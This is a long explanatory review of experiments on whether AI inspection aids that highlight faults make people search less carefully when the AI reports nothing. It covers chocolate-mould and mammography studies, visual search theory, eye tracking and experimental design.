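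This looks like a small-scale version of people trusting a system when it reports nothing because it explains itself well. The placement of the marks gave no information about the unmarked images, but it changed what people believed about those images and how long they searched them. One possible reason is that people assumed a cue that often pointed to the wrong place would also miss the T by failing to appear. By the formula above, someone who assumed that every failure was a missing mark would estimate the risk at 20% with the high-predictive circles and 43% with the low-predictive ones. People's actual estimates differed in the same direction but by much less.

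Participants gave their estimates at the end, so searching less could have led to the estimates, rather than the reverse. Some people may also have partly noticed that unmarked images never contained a T. Moher and colleagues doubt this, since the average estimates were well above zero and accuracy on these images was about the same in all three groups. The low-predictive group could also have learned this rule but didn't speed up, which supports their view. But people with more reliable circles may have paid closer attention to when circles appeared, and so been more likely to notice the rule. Both of these groups also had marks, so the experiment compares more reliable marks with less reliable ones, not a system that explains its decisions with one that gives only a verdict.

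### How a lower risk could shorten the search

When people stop searching depends largely on how likely they think a target is to be present, according to the review *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*. The earlier example illustrates how much a belief about sensitivity could matter. Suppose an inspector scans each mould at a steady rate and never overlooks a fault once their eyes reach it. With a sensitivity of 0.8, 20 of the 830 unmarked moulds are faulty. After searching half of every mould, the inspector would have found ten of the 20, and the risk that a mould is faulty when no fault has been found in it would have fallen to 1.2%. An inspector who believes the sensitivity is 0.9 would put the risk at 1.2% before searching at all.

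If both inspectors stop once they judge the remaining risk to have reached the same level, the more trusting one leaves twice as much of the mould unsearched, for example 20% instead of 10%. If the two systems are actually equally sensitive, the more trusting inspector will overlook twice as many of the faults that the system missed. Real inspectors don't calculate like this, and they can miss faults in areas they have searched, but the example shows that a fairly small error about sensitivity could have noticeable effects.

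Shorter searches are easier to detect on correct rejections than on AI misses. Inspectors search an intact mould until they give up, so any change in when they stop changes the response time. Many searches of a faulty mould end before that point because the inspector finds the fault. Müller and colleagues point out that if reassurance only takes effect late in a long search, it can't affect faults that people have already found. An experiment with easy faults could therefore find faster correct rejections but no extra omission errors, even if people were reassured.

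Research on rare targets suggests that expectations affect both when people stop searching and what they accept as a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model with two thresholds. The quitting threshold is how long people search before they answer "absent", and the identification threshold is how much evidence they need before they call something a target. When targets become rare, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%. An unmarked case is in effect a case from a low-prevalence set, so there too people might stop sooner and demand more evidence of anything they do find.

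The parallel is limited because inspectors seldom get feedback on unmarked cases. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which rare targets made people more reluctant to report a target only when they got feedback on their answers. Without feedback, people seem to adjust less to how rare the targets are. But a system that reports "okay" raises inspectors' expectation that a case is clear, even if they haven't learned this from experience.

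### Seeing a sign and deciding it is harmless

Reinterpretation would also produce omission errors, but the person might search just as thoroughly as before. Eye tracking could help distinguish reinterpretation from early stopping. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman use a classification that radiology researchers proposed in 1978. In a search error, the person never looks at the target. In a recognition error, they look at it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they look at it for a long time and still don't report it. Early stopping should cause more search errors and reinterpretation should cause more decision errors, but recognition errors are harder to attribute to either one.

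The task also matters. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, which again used Ts and Ls, decision errors were extremely rare, because people who look properly at a letter can usually tell whether it is a T. The chocolate moulds are similar, because every visible deviation is a fault. Müller and colleagues point out that in more complex images the absence of a cue might reassure people that an ambiguous sign is harmless, but that their own task left little room for this. Mammograms leave much more room for it, because they often contain ambiguous signs.

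Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, looked for such effects in the paper forms from the original trial with 50 readers. The readers had drawn each feature they noticed on a diagram and rated how suspicious it was. The researchers entered 2,889 of these reports, covering 59 cancers, into a database. They excluded the cancers that every reader had recalled both with and without the aid, which left 45. An expert had identified 82 visible signs of cancer in those 45, and the aid had correctly marked 48 of the signs.

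| | Change in readers noting it, with the aid | Change in readers calling it suspicious, with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of cancer the aid marked correctly | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Signs of cancer with no mark or the wrong type of mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Harmless areas the aid marked | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

All of these changes were statistically significant. There was no significant change across all the signs of cancer, because the gains on marked signs and the losses on unmarked ones roughly cancelled out. These opposite changes show that readers had not simply ignored the marks.

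Alberdi and colleagues go further and conclude that readers were apparently using the marks to judge how malignant a feature was after they had already found it, which is not what the manufacturer intended. They may be right, but the figures for unmarked signs don't establish it. If readers had still noted these signs but rated them as less suspicious, the second column would have fallen more than the first, but it fell slightly less. Most of the loss came from signs that readers no longer noted at all. Readers were asked to record only features that seemed to indicate cancer or to need further investigation, so the forms might not distinguish a reader who saw a sign and dismissed it from one who never saw it.

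The results for harmless areas are ambiguous too. Marks led readers to note many more of these areas and to call some of them suspicious. Readers might have seen the areas anyway and taken the mark as a reason to worry. Or the mark might have drawn their attention to areas they would otherwise have overlooked, which they then misjudged without further influence from the aid.

These results are also hard to apply to absent-signal trials because Alberdi and colleagues analysed single features, and an unmarked sign could be on a mammogram that had marks elsewhere. Only four or five of the trial's 60 cancers had no mark at all, so most of the unmarked signs were probably on mammograms with other marks. Readers may have missed these signs because the other marks distracted them.

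Other evidence makes reinterpretation plausible. When the radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had AI, they dropped many findings, almost all of which they had rated as borderline. They had seen something in these cases when they read them unaided, so a failure to search isn't the most natural explanation. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who is unsure about a faint sign might recall the woman if working alone, but with an aid might wait to see whether it marks the sign. They also give a reason for stricter decisions that doesn't involve reassurance. A screening programme can follow up only a limited number of women, so if the aid's prompts lead readers to recall more of them, readers may compensate by becoming stricter about everything else.

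Seeing an explanation can change how people judge something they have found. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll showed people pictures of faulty chocolate bars and asked whether to keep or discard each one. In half of the trials, a heatmap showed which areas had led an AI to judge the bar faulty. With the heatmap, people discarded more of the bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer of those with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when they relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original picture. The experiment didn't address whether a missing heatmap has any such influence.

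### The pace of marked cases may carry over

Marks make some cases very quick. If people get used to finding targets in a second or two, they may stop searching sooner on every case, whatever they think of the system.

The classic model of when people stop searching relies on feedback. People search a little less after each correct "absent" response and a lot more after learning that they missed a target. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, object that people rarely learn about their misses outside the laboratory. But people do know how long it took to find the targets they found, and the researchers suspected that they use those times to judge how long to search.

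To test the idea, the researchers had to change how quickly people found targets without changing how the images looked. Participants looked for a small ring with a gap at the top among 24 rings with gaps. Half of the trials never had such a ring. In the other half, after a set time, the computer added one during the person's next eye movement, at the spot where their gaze landed. People do not notice changes that happen while their eyes are moving. All 38 participants did one block of trials with a set time of two seconds and another with four seconds, and received no feedback.

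People found the targets 1.85 seconds sooner in the two-second block. They also gave up 0.65 seconds sooner on trials without a target, in searches that lasted about ten seconds. The evidence from this experiment alone is modest (*p* = 0.04), but Becker and colleagues report that across their experiments, people who found targets faster also inspected fewer items before answering "absent". These experiments involved no aid, so trust in an aid can't explain why people gave up sooner.

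Pace carry-over could account for much of what Moher and colleagues found. The high-predictive group found Ts about 1.5 seconds faster on average than the group without circles. In Becker's experiment, each second saved in finding targets went with about a third of a second less searching when there was no target. At that rate, the high-predictive group should have given up about half a second sooner on images without a circle, and they gave up 0.85 seconds sooner. The low-predictive group found Ts no faster on average than the group without circles, so it should not have given up sooner, and it didn't. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to mean a great deal, but both pace carry-over and inference from silence predict the pattern across the groups.

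People can see straight away whether a case has a mark, so they might keep one pace for marked cases and another for the rest. Becker and colleagues did not test this, because they changed the pace between blocks and participants never had to keep two paces at once. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, tested something closer by mixing two searches from trial to trial. Targets appeared in 10%, 50% or 90% of trials in one search and always in 50% in the other. How common targets were in the first search affected performance in the second, but only when the items in the two searches looked alike. Marked and unmarked moulds look alike apart from the red box, so the pace for one might affect the pace for the other. However, the experiment varied how common targets were, not pace, and the box may be enough for people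 to treat the two kinds of trial separately.

If people search unmarked cases faster because they keep up the pace they set on marked ones, the effect should depend on the number of marked cases and the time the marks save on each. In cancer screening with a system that marks few cases, people would have little chance to pick up that pace. The inference that an unmarked case is clear would be strongest there, because it is nearly always correct. A laboratory experiment that marks half the images could therefore shorten searches through a change of pace that would hardly occur in a clinic.

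### Effort saved on marked cases

Saved effort can counteract this reassurance. If a box lets an inspector settle one mould at a glance, the inspector should be less tired when the next mould has no box, and might search it more thoroughly. This is one possible interpretation of a result from Bernstein and colleagues. It would mean that an explaining system reduces omission errors on AI misses, even though the screen on those trials is the same as a verdict-only system's. A less tired inspector might also search just as thoroughly in less time, so quicker correct rejections don't necessarily mean less care.

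The experiment by Moher and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version of this account, in which people use the time they save on marked cases to search the unmarked ones. The high-predictive group saved well over a second on each circled T but spent less time on the images without circles. Less time doesn't necessarily mean less effort, though, and because those images never contained a T, the results can't show whether the group searched them better or worse.

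Marks can also take effort to check. Alberdi and colleagues note in their 2009 paper that radiologists feel they have to work out why each prompt is there, and the aid in the mammography trial was known to place about two prompts per case, most of them false. Checking them can leave too little time and attention for the rest of the search, even among readers who don't trust the aid. Marks are therefore most likely to save effort when they are mostly right and easy to check, as with a box around a broken chocolate bar. If a system keeps marking harmless areas, people may search the unmarked cases badly simply because they are tired.

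## How can an experiment isolate the effect of being able to explain?

An experimenter can show two people the same intact mould with the same "okay" verdict, but tell only one of them that the system draws a box around any fault it finds. Their screens are identical, so if the person who knows about the boxes stops looking sooner, the cause must be that knowledge or what they experienced in other trials.

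Alarms don't allow such a clean comparison. When the system reports "faulty" and draws a red box around a fracture, the box changes what people believe, but it also helps them find the fracture faster by showing them where it is.

### Matching the cases

The images have to be the same in each condition too, because some faults are much harder to see than others. In the first chocolate experiment, people misjudged 4% of the moulds with air bubbles and 45% of those with fractures. If the faults the AI missed included a few more fractures in one condition, the extra errors could look like an effect of the system.

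Müller and colleagues matched each trial in one condition with a trial in the other. The trials that even-numbered participants saw in their explaining block appeared in odd-numbered participants' verdict-only block, with the fault on the same bar but without the boxes. Every participant worked with both systems. Careless participants and difficult moulds therefore affected both conditions equally.

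The paired trials also share a label. A trial labelled as having a misplaced highlight keeps that label in the verdict-only block, even though the participant sees no box there. Alberdi and colleagues similarly sorted their unaided readers' decisions by what the aid had marked on each film.

Li and colleagues used an even closer match in an experiment with Ts and Ls. Each participant saw every display twice, once with yellow squares around all the letters and once without. The squares came first for half of the displays. Repeating displays also shows whether omission errors are random lapses. Suppose someone misses 30% of the targets on each showing. If these are independent lapses, the person will miss 9% of the targets both times (0.3 × 0.3). If the misses are all targets that this person can never see, the figure will be 30%.

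An experiment on explanations could show each participant the same AI misses with both systems. This would identify the faults that a person misses with either system, which provide no evidence about vigilance and dilute any difference between the systems. However, participants may remember a case. A gap of two weeks or more, as in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, reduces that risk, but the order of the two conditions should also vary between participants, which it did not in that study.

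### Why an experiment needs both kinds of absent-signal trial

Someone who finishes sooner on a correct rejection saves time and does no harm, because there was nothing to find. An experiment needs AI misses to test whether shorter searches lead people to overlook more targets. Any increase in overlooked targets may be small even when search time clearly falls.

Suppose an inspector scans the 81 bars of a mould at 20 bars a second and notices every fault they look at. They cover 68 bars in 3.4 seconds and 64 in 3.2 seconds. Stopping 0.2 seconds sooner leaves four more bars unsearched, which adds about five omission errors per hundred AI misses. If each person sees 15 AI misses, they make less than one extra error.

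Few experiments could detect a difference of that size. Suppose 30 people see 15 AI misses with each system and overlook about 40% of them. Even if everyone responds to the explanations in the same way, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about nine percentage points. With nine AI misses per person and system, the difference would have to be about 12 points, and with 60, nearly five. A non-significant result on AI misses is therefore weak evidence that explanations do no harm, unless the experiment is large. Recruiting more people is usually a better remedy than showing each person more AI misses, because more misses make the system less accurate and give people a good reason to distrust it.

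### Time, errors and eye movements

Response time is the easiest measure. The chocolate experiments measured it from when the mould appeared to when the participant pressed a key. A shorter time on correct rejections shows that people finished sooner, but not whether they looked at fewer bars or spent less time on each one.

Eye tracking can separate two changes in how people search. Looking at fewer items is a sign that they stop early, while spending less time on each suggests that they need less evidence to dismiss it. Becker and colleagues measured how many rings people looked at before answering "absent", and how long they looked at each. In a version of the experiment where 80% of the displays had a target, people looked at 77% of the rings when they had been finding targets quickly and 81% when they had been finding them slowly. They also spent slightly less time on each ring when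 they had been finding targets quickly, 331 milliseconds compared with 345.

When the AI misses a fault, the useful measure is whether the participant looked at it, because this separates people who never looked from people who looked and dismissed it. Müller and colleagues drew an invisible square 100 pixels wide around each fault, which was about 20 pixels wide, and counted the trials on which the participant's gaze paused inside the square. They did the same for imaginary faults on intact moulds to find out how often participants would look there by chance.

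A pause near the fault doesn't prove that the person noticed it. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine used gaze to classify the errors radiologists made when they missed nodules in chest X-rays. About 30% were search errors, in which the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, and about 45% were decision errors, in which it stayed longer.

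*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that a single time cutoff may misclassify errors, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. A single distance cutoff has the same problem. Li and colleagues note that looking two degrees away from a letter might be enough to identify a high-contrast T but not a faint one, so they measured how close the gaze came to each missed target.

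In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, where people had only 0.8 seconds to search, how close their gaze came to the target predicted whether they would find it. When a found target and a missed one were paired at random, gaze had come closer to the found one about 70% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but it leaves many individual errors unexplained, so eye tracking is better at showing that one kind of error has become more common than at diagnosing a particular miss.

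### Sensitivity and threshold after an "okay"

Omission errors can mislead on their own, because someone who calls every mould faulty never makes any. Signal detection theory avoids this by also counting commission errors. For the present question, the calculation should use absent-signal trials alone. Let *H* be the share of AI misses on which the person reports a fault, and *F* the share of correct rejections on which they do. Then

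*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

where *d*′ is the ability to tell faulty moulds from intact ones and *c* is the threshold for reporting a fault. Here are two invented results for an explaining system, with a verdict-only system for comparison.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only system | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Explaining system, stricter inspectors | 50% | 3% | 1.88 | 0.94 |
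| Explaining system, less thorough inspectors | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Both groups with the explaining system overlook ten more faults per hundred AI misses. The stricter inspectors also make fewer commission errors, so their *d*′ hardly changes. The less thorough inspectors make no fewer commission errors, so their *d*′ falls, as one would expect if they had searched less of each mould. *c* rises in both groups, so a higher *c* doesn't by itself show that people have become more reluctant to report what they see.

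Including trials with alarms in the analysis would hide any loss of vigilance when the system reports "okay". Correct boxes help people find faults, so *d*′ across all trials could rise with an explaining system even if people had become careless on the "okay" trials.

The formulas also work badly when people almost never report a fault on an intact mould, because *z*(0) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues describe a standard correction, which replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of trials. With this correction, someone who finds half of the faults the AI missed and makes no commission errors has a *d*′ of 1.96 with 20 correct rejections and 2.58 with 100, although their behaviour is the same. The two conditions therefore need equal numbers of correct rejections. Even then, if commission errors are very rare, *d*′ adds little to a plain count of omissions.

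### What each account predicts

The table compares an explaining system with an equally accurate verdict-only system. "Acceptance" means agreeing with a false "faulty" verdict.

| Account | Correct rejections | AI misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge makes no difference | Same | Same | Same, apart from the effect of the box itself |
| Reassurance (inference from silence) | Faster "okay" | More omission errors | No more acceptance |
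| Halo | Faster "okay" | More omission errors | More acceptance |
| Early stopping, from either belief | Fewer items inspected | More errors where the eyes never reached the target | Depends on the belief |
| Reinterpretation, from either belief | Fewer commission errors, perhaps in the same time | More errors after a look at the target | Depends on the belief |
| Saved effort | Equally careful or more careful search, perhaps faster | Fewer omission errors | No clear prediction |
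| Pace carry-over | Faster "okay" | More omission errors | Faster decisions, no more acceptance |

Reassurance, halo and pace carry-over should all have the same effect on absent-signal trials. False alarms should help to identify a halo, because only a halo should make people more willing to accept them.

The box itself can also affect how people respond to a false alarm. Müller and colleagues expected people to check the highlighted bar, see that it was intact and quickly decide that the whole mould was fine. A halo would make people readier to believe the alarm, but the box would give them evidence against it, and the two effects could cancel out. In a mammogram, a box around a harmless but odd-looking shadow might instead persuade people to accept the alarm even without a halo. So the usual comparison on false alarms can neither establish a halo nor rule one out.

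### Knowing about the marks without seeing them

An additional control group, the informed group, would help isolate the effect of being able to explain. The experimenter would tell these people that the system can mark the faults it finds, show them an example, and then explain that the marks are off for this session. A verdict-only group would hear nothing about marks, and a full group would hear about them and see them.

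The informed and verdict-only groups would see the same screens on every trial, including false alarms, so any difference between them would come only from what the informed group had been told. If the informed group accepted more false alarms, that would be good evidence of a halo. Pace carry-over and saved effort could not be the cause, because neither group would see marks that speed up the other trials. Comparing the full group with the informed group would then show what seeing the marks adds.

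The weakness of this control is that when the marks are off, a missing mark no longer means that the system found nothing. The informed group could still trust an "okay" more because it comes from a system that can explain itself, but they couldn't be reassured by the missing mark. An experiment could avoid this by leaving the marks on and starting the session with about 20 absent-signal trials. People would then know that the system would box any fault it found, but would not yet have seen a box during the task. So many "okay" verdicts in a row might make faults seem rare, but the verdict-only group would see the same run.

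If trust depends on having seen many correct boxes, only the full group would change, and the change should grow during the session. The same pattern could appear if the full group finds boxed faults quickly and then keeps up that pace on the absent-signal trials. To test this, a further group could use a verdict-only system but see more conspicuous faults whenever the system correctly reports one, so that they find those faults as quickly as the full group does. If this group also hurries through the absent-signal trials, a change of pace is enough to explain the result.

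### Design choices that create or hide an effect

An experiment may hide an effect when faults are common. Two-thirds of the chocolate moulds were faulty, so people may have kept searching whatever they thought of the system. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80 in the threshold for reporting one), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Feedback after every trial can also hide an effect, because people would learn from it how often the system misses a fault, and the explanations could then influence their beliefs less.

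Errors in the explanations can also bias the comparison, even if both systems give the same verdicts. In the second chocolate experiment, each block of 150 trials had 100 alarms, of which 15 were false. In the explaining block, another 15 alarms had a box in the wrong place. Someone who checked every box would therefore find 30 on intact bars, whereas a careful inspector with the verdict-only system would find only 15 false alarms. This made the explaining system look less accurate, which could have reduced people's trust in its "okay" verdicts and hidden part of any reassuring effect of the explanations. An experiment without misplaced highlights would avoid the problem.

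The ratio of misses to false alarms also matters. Müller and colleagues simulated equal numbers of each, but they note that designers usually make real systems more prone to false alarms than to misses. People would have better reason to trust such a system when it reports nothing.

Time limits can hide an effect by forcing everyone to stop. Participants in the chocolate experiments had five seconds, and the researchers dropped the trials that ran over, which made up about 4% of trials in the second experiment. These were the longest searches, so if more of them came from the verdict-only block, dropping them would make the two blocks look more alike. Moher and colleagues allowed 20 seconds, which rarely cut anyone off, though they excluded eight people who ran out of time on more than five trials.

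Block order is harder to fix. Someone who starts with the explaining system will remember the boxes when they move on to the verdict-only system, and may keep the same pace or level of trust. Alternating the order between participants balances this effect but doesn't remove it. Moher and colleagues suspect a similar problem in an earlier experiment by Russell and Kunar, where most people had done many trials with very rare targets before the session with common ones. Comparing only the first blocks would avoid such carry-over but would discard half the data. Work done outside the AI blocks can also interfere. Participants in the first chocolate experiment worked without AI before, between and after the two AI blocks. Müller and colleagues thought this might have made participants more self-reliant, so they dropped the blocks without AI from the second experiment.

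The system's display when it finds nothing may also matter. In the chocolate experiments, a message that the chocolate was "okay" appeared for 1.5 seconds before each mould. The mammography aid that Alberdi and colleagues studied left the film unmarked. People who have just seen "okay" learn nothing more about the verdict from a missing box, so the ability to explain may have less influence than it would if the missing box were the only sign that the system had found nothing. *The message matters* reports that changes to an aid's binary recommendations affect cancer detection when cancers are rare, so results from one kind of display may not hold for another.

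The timing of the message determines which mechanisms an experiment can detect. The organisers of the mammography trial told readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the aid's output. Missing marks could not have led a reader who followed this instruction to cut the first search short, but they could still have led the reader to dismiss a sign already found. In the chocolate task, people knew the verdict before they started to search, so it could affect the whole search.

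Finally, people have to understand that the system can explain itself. Müller and colleagues showed participants example screens from both systems and told them before each block whether there would be highlights. They did not tell anyone how accurate the system was. Before the first block, everyone completed ten practice trials in which the system gave only verdicts, all of them correct. An experiment could check what people had understood by asking them whether the system could show where a fault was, and how likely they thought a fault was after an "okay". Moher and colleagues asked a similar question about images without a circle, but only at the end. Telling some participants exactly how many faults the system misses, with and without explanations, would also help separate a halo from a mistaken estimate of sensitivity.

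## What happened when inspectors used an AI that could show its reasons?

In both chocolate experiments, people passed intact moulds sooner when the AI could explain itself, although the screen showed nothing extra on those trials. But they did not clearly overlook more of the faults the AI missed. The two results seem to conflict, since people who stop searching sooner should sometimes stop before reaching the fault.

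Müller and colleagues released the work as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing & Service Industries* in January 2024. Each experiment had 30 participants from a pool at TUD Dresden University of Technology. They were 25 years old on average and received course credit or €8 an hour. The researchers call them a student sample, so the results may not apply to professional inspectors.

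### Two versions of the task

Each trial opened with the AI's verdict, either "Machine Learning: chocolate is faulty!" in red or "Machine Learning: chocolate is okay!" in white. The mould then appeared, and the participant had five seconds to press one key for faulty or another for okay. An eye tracker recorded gaze position 1,000 times a second. Each participant did one block of trials with a system that gave only verdicts and one with a system that also explained them, on matched moulds.

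Experiment 1 used six kinds of fault: air bubbles, fractures, hairs, imprints, nuts and scratches. The lighting varied across the mould, and participants could press the space bar to see an intact mould for comparison. Some faults were so conspicuous that people hardly had to search, so for Experiment 2 the researchers used only fractures, the hardest kind to spot. They also copied a single bar into every position to make the lighting uniform, and removed the comparison image. They replaced four participants: one judged the AI instead of the chocolate, one fell asleep, and two could see almost none of the faults.

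In each 90-trial block of Experiment 1, the AI made 42 correct detections, 21 correct rejections, and nine each of misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights. Experiment 2 used the same proportions in blocks of 150 trials, so each block had 15 AI misses. Two-thirds of the moulds had a fault. Müller and colleagues describe the system as 70% reliable, counting misplaced highlights as errors. The AI's verdict was right on 80% of trials, but its "okay" verdicts were right only 70% of the time.

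In the table, each cell gives the verdict-only system first and the explaining system second. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Time, Exp. 1 | Errors, Exp. 1 | Time, Exp. 2 | Errors, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 1.6 → 1.1 s* | 19.3 → 5.0%* | 3.2 → 1.2 s* | 32.7 → 1.9%* |
| Misplaced highlight | 1.6 → 1.7 s | 17.2 → 27.4%* | 3.1 → 2.9 s | 29.3 → 54.1%* |
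| False alarm | 2.9 → 2.4 s* | 7.9 → 8.1% | 4.1 → 3.1 s* | 9.5 → 6.7% |
| AI miss | 1.6 → 1.5 s | 23.3 → 25.9% | 3.2 → 3.0 s | 43.1 → 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 2.6 → 2.3 s* | 1.9 → 1.1% | 3.7 → 3.5 s* | 2.8 → 2.2% |

The AI that explained its decisions reduced the overall error rate from 14.3% to 8.7% in Experiment 1 and from 24.3% to 12.5% in Experiment 2, mostly because people rarely overlooked a fault with a box around it.

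### When the system marked nothing

On correct rejections, people answered "okay" 0.285 seconds (11%) sooner with the explaining system than with the verdict-only system in Experiment 1, and about 0.2 seconds (5%) sooner in Experiment 2. After the first experiment, Müller and colleagues thought the result was odd enough to need replicating before anyone drew conclusions from it. The result appeared again in Experiment 2, with new people and harder faults, so it is probably real.

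On AI misses, the differences between the two systems were not significant. Omission errors rose from 23.3% with the verdict-only system to 25.9% with the explaining one in Experiment 1, and from 43.1% to 50.9% in Experiment 2. Eye movements hardly changed. In Experiment 1, inspectors looked at the area around the fault on 83.9% of AI misses with both systems. In Experiment 2, they looked there on 68.9% with the verdict-only system and 68.4% with the explaining one.

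These gaze figures are more informative than the error rates because they come with an exact *p* value for Experiment 2 (*p* = 0.887). That value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly seven percentage points either side of the half-point fall. So the explaining system could have kept people's gaze from reaching a few of every hundred faults the AI missed, but probably no more than about eight.

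### When the box was in the wrong place

Misplaced highlights made people miss many more faults. In Experiment 2, people missed 29.3% of the faults on these trials without boxes and 54.1% when the box surrounded an intact bar. They also spent less time looking at the rest of the mould, 1.6 seconds with the box compared with 2.6 without it. Their total response time hardly changed because they spent some of it examining the box.

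Nearly all of this harm can be explained by people not looking near the fault. In Experiment 2, the share of trials on which they looked there fell by 21.3 points and errors rose by 24.8 points. In Experiment 1, looks fell by 10.3 points and errors rose by 10.2 points. People who found nothing in the box often decided that the mould was fine and never got to the real fault. The eye tracking could therefore have detected a large loss of search in these same people when the AI missed a fault, if there had been one.

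With the explaining system, though, people overlooked about the same share of faults when the highlights were misplaced (54.1%) as when the AI missed the fault (50.9%). Müller and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two in the table to the results without boxes. There, people overlooked 43.1% of faults after an "okay" verdict but only 29.3% on the comparison trials for misplaced highlights, where the verdict was "faulty".

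The verdict alone seems to have mattered a good deal. In Experiment 2, people using the verdict-only system overlooked on average about 32% of the faulty moulds it correctly called "faulty", 11 points fewer than among those it wrongly called "okay", though the faults were equally hard to see. Part of this gap may come from people searching harder after "faulty" rather than easing off after "okay", so it doesn't measure the harm of an "okay" compared with having no aid. But any errors that the ability to explain adds when the AI misses a fault come on top of an error rate that was already high.

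### Did people find the faults before reassurance could matter?

Müller and colleagues use the length of the searches to explain why they found no effect on AI misses. In Experiment 2, people searched intact moulds for at least 0.75 seconds longer than moulds with a fault the AI had missed. If reassurance only affects the end of a long search, it would have come too late in about half of the AI misses, because people had already found the fault. In their words, reassurance "only made the difference between a long and a very long search time".

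This is correct for the faults that people found early, but they missed the other half. Those searches ended with an "okay", like the searches of intact moulds, so reassurance could have shortened them just as easily. The important question is how many more faults people would have found if they had kept looking.

A rough estimate suggests that people would miss very few extra faults by stopping 0.2 seconds sooner. With the verdict-only system in Experiment 2, people found 57% of the faults that the AI missed, and they gave up on intact moulds after about 3.7 seconds. If they found faults at a steady rate, each second of searching revealed about 15 of every hundred faults the AI missed, so stopping 0.2 seconds sooner would mean missing about three more per hundred. The real number is probably lower, since the faults still hidden after three seconds tend to be the hard ones.

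On this estimate, the speed-up on correct rejections was too small to cause more than a few extra omission errors, and an experiment with 30 people could not have detected so few. The observed rise of 7.8 points is larger than expected from the shorter searches, but it may be noise.

If the rise is real, early stopping doesn't explain it well. In Experiment 2, when the AI missed a fault, people looked near it more often than they reported a fault. The gap was 12 percentage points with the verdict-only system and 19 with the explaining one. People looked near the fault equally often with both systems, but reported one less often with the explaining system. That would fit people who glanced at a fracture and either failed to register it or dismissed it.

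The evidence for this is weak. The area that counted as "near the fault" was nearly three bars wide, so inspectors looking inside it could have been looking at a neighbouring bar. The task also gave them little opportunity to dismiss a fault as harmless. Still, the comparison shows why equal numbers of looks don't prove that people were equally careful.

### Pace, and the five-second limit

Pace carry-over could also explain why inspectors said "okay" to intact moulds faster, even if nothing had reassured them. In the first ring-search experiment by Becker and colleagues, for each second people saved finding targets, they searched about a third of a second less when there was no target. In a second version, where 80% of displays had a target, people found targets 2.06 seconds sooner and gave up on displays without one 1.08 seconds sooner, or about half a second for each second saved.

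In the first chocolate experiment, people made correct detections 0.54 seconds faster with boxes. At Becker's rates, they should also have passed intact moulds 0.19 to 0.28 seconds sooner. They passed them 0.285 seconds sooner, so a change of pace could account for the whole effect.

In the second experiment, the boxes saved 2.0 seconds, almost four times as much as in the first. At the same rates, people should have inspected intact moulds 0.7 to 1.1 seconds faster, but they were only about 0.2 seconds faster. This effect was no larger than in the first experiment, which counts against a simple pace effect. The result fits the reassurance explanation better, because the boxes were right equally often in both experiments and so gave people about the same reason to trust a missing box.

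The time limit weakens this argument considerably. With the verdict-only system in Experiment 2, people took 3.7 seconds on average to pass an intact mould and could not take more than five. If they had been free to search for six or seven seconds, the gap between the systems might have been much wider. The spread of response times supports this. Participants' average times for correctly passing intact moulds had a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds with the verdict-only system and 0.6 with the explaining one. We would expect this if the limit had compressed the differences between people when they were using the slower, verdict-only system. In Experiment 1, where only 0.6% of trials ran over the limit, the standard deviations were 0.8 seconds with the verdict-only system and 0.7 with the explaining one.

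The interpretation also depends on whether the speed-up is measured in seconds or as a percentage of search time. The people in Becker's experiments searched for about ten seconds when there was no target, so their speed-up was 6 to 11% of the search. The chocolate inspectors' speed-up was 11% and 5%. As percentages, the results of both experiments are consistent with a change of pace.

The results on AI misses do not distinguish between the pace and reassurance explanations, since both predict more omission errors there. *How did I miss that?*, a study of how radiologists overlook things they were not looking for, describes the problem that pace creates. It reports that when people search for a mixture of easy and hard targets, they miss a relatively high proportion of the hard ones, perhaps because the quickly found easy targets influence when they quit. In the explaining block, the boxed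 faults were the easy targets and the AI misses were the hard ones.

Müller and colleagues randomised the order of trials within each block and have made their data public, so the data could partly test whether pace carries over from one trial to the next. If it does, people should pass an intact mould sooner just after a trial with a boxed fault than after several trials without a box. Reassurance would not obviously produce this pattern.

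The limit probably affected omission errors as well. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) compared five-second and ten-second limits. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images for guns and knives by moving a small window over each image with a mouse. In half of the trials, a verdict-only aid with 85% accuracy indicated whether there was a threat.

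With a five-second limit, people missed about nine more targets per hundred. They uncovered less of the target-free bags before passing them, their sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and they wanted more evidence before reporting a threat. The limit had about the same effect with and without the aid. Moving a window is slower than moving one's eyes, so five seconds was a tighter limit in the bag task than in the chocolate task. But the time limit probably still explains some of the 43% of faults that people overlooked with the verdict-only system in Experiment 2.

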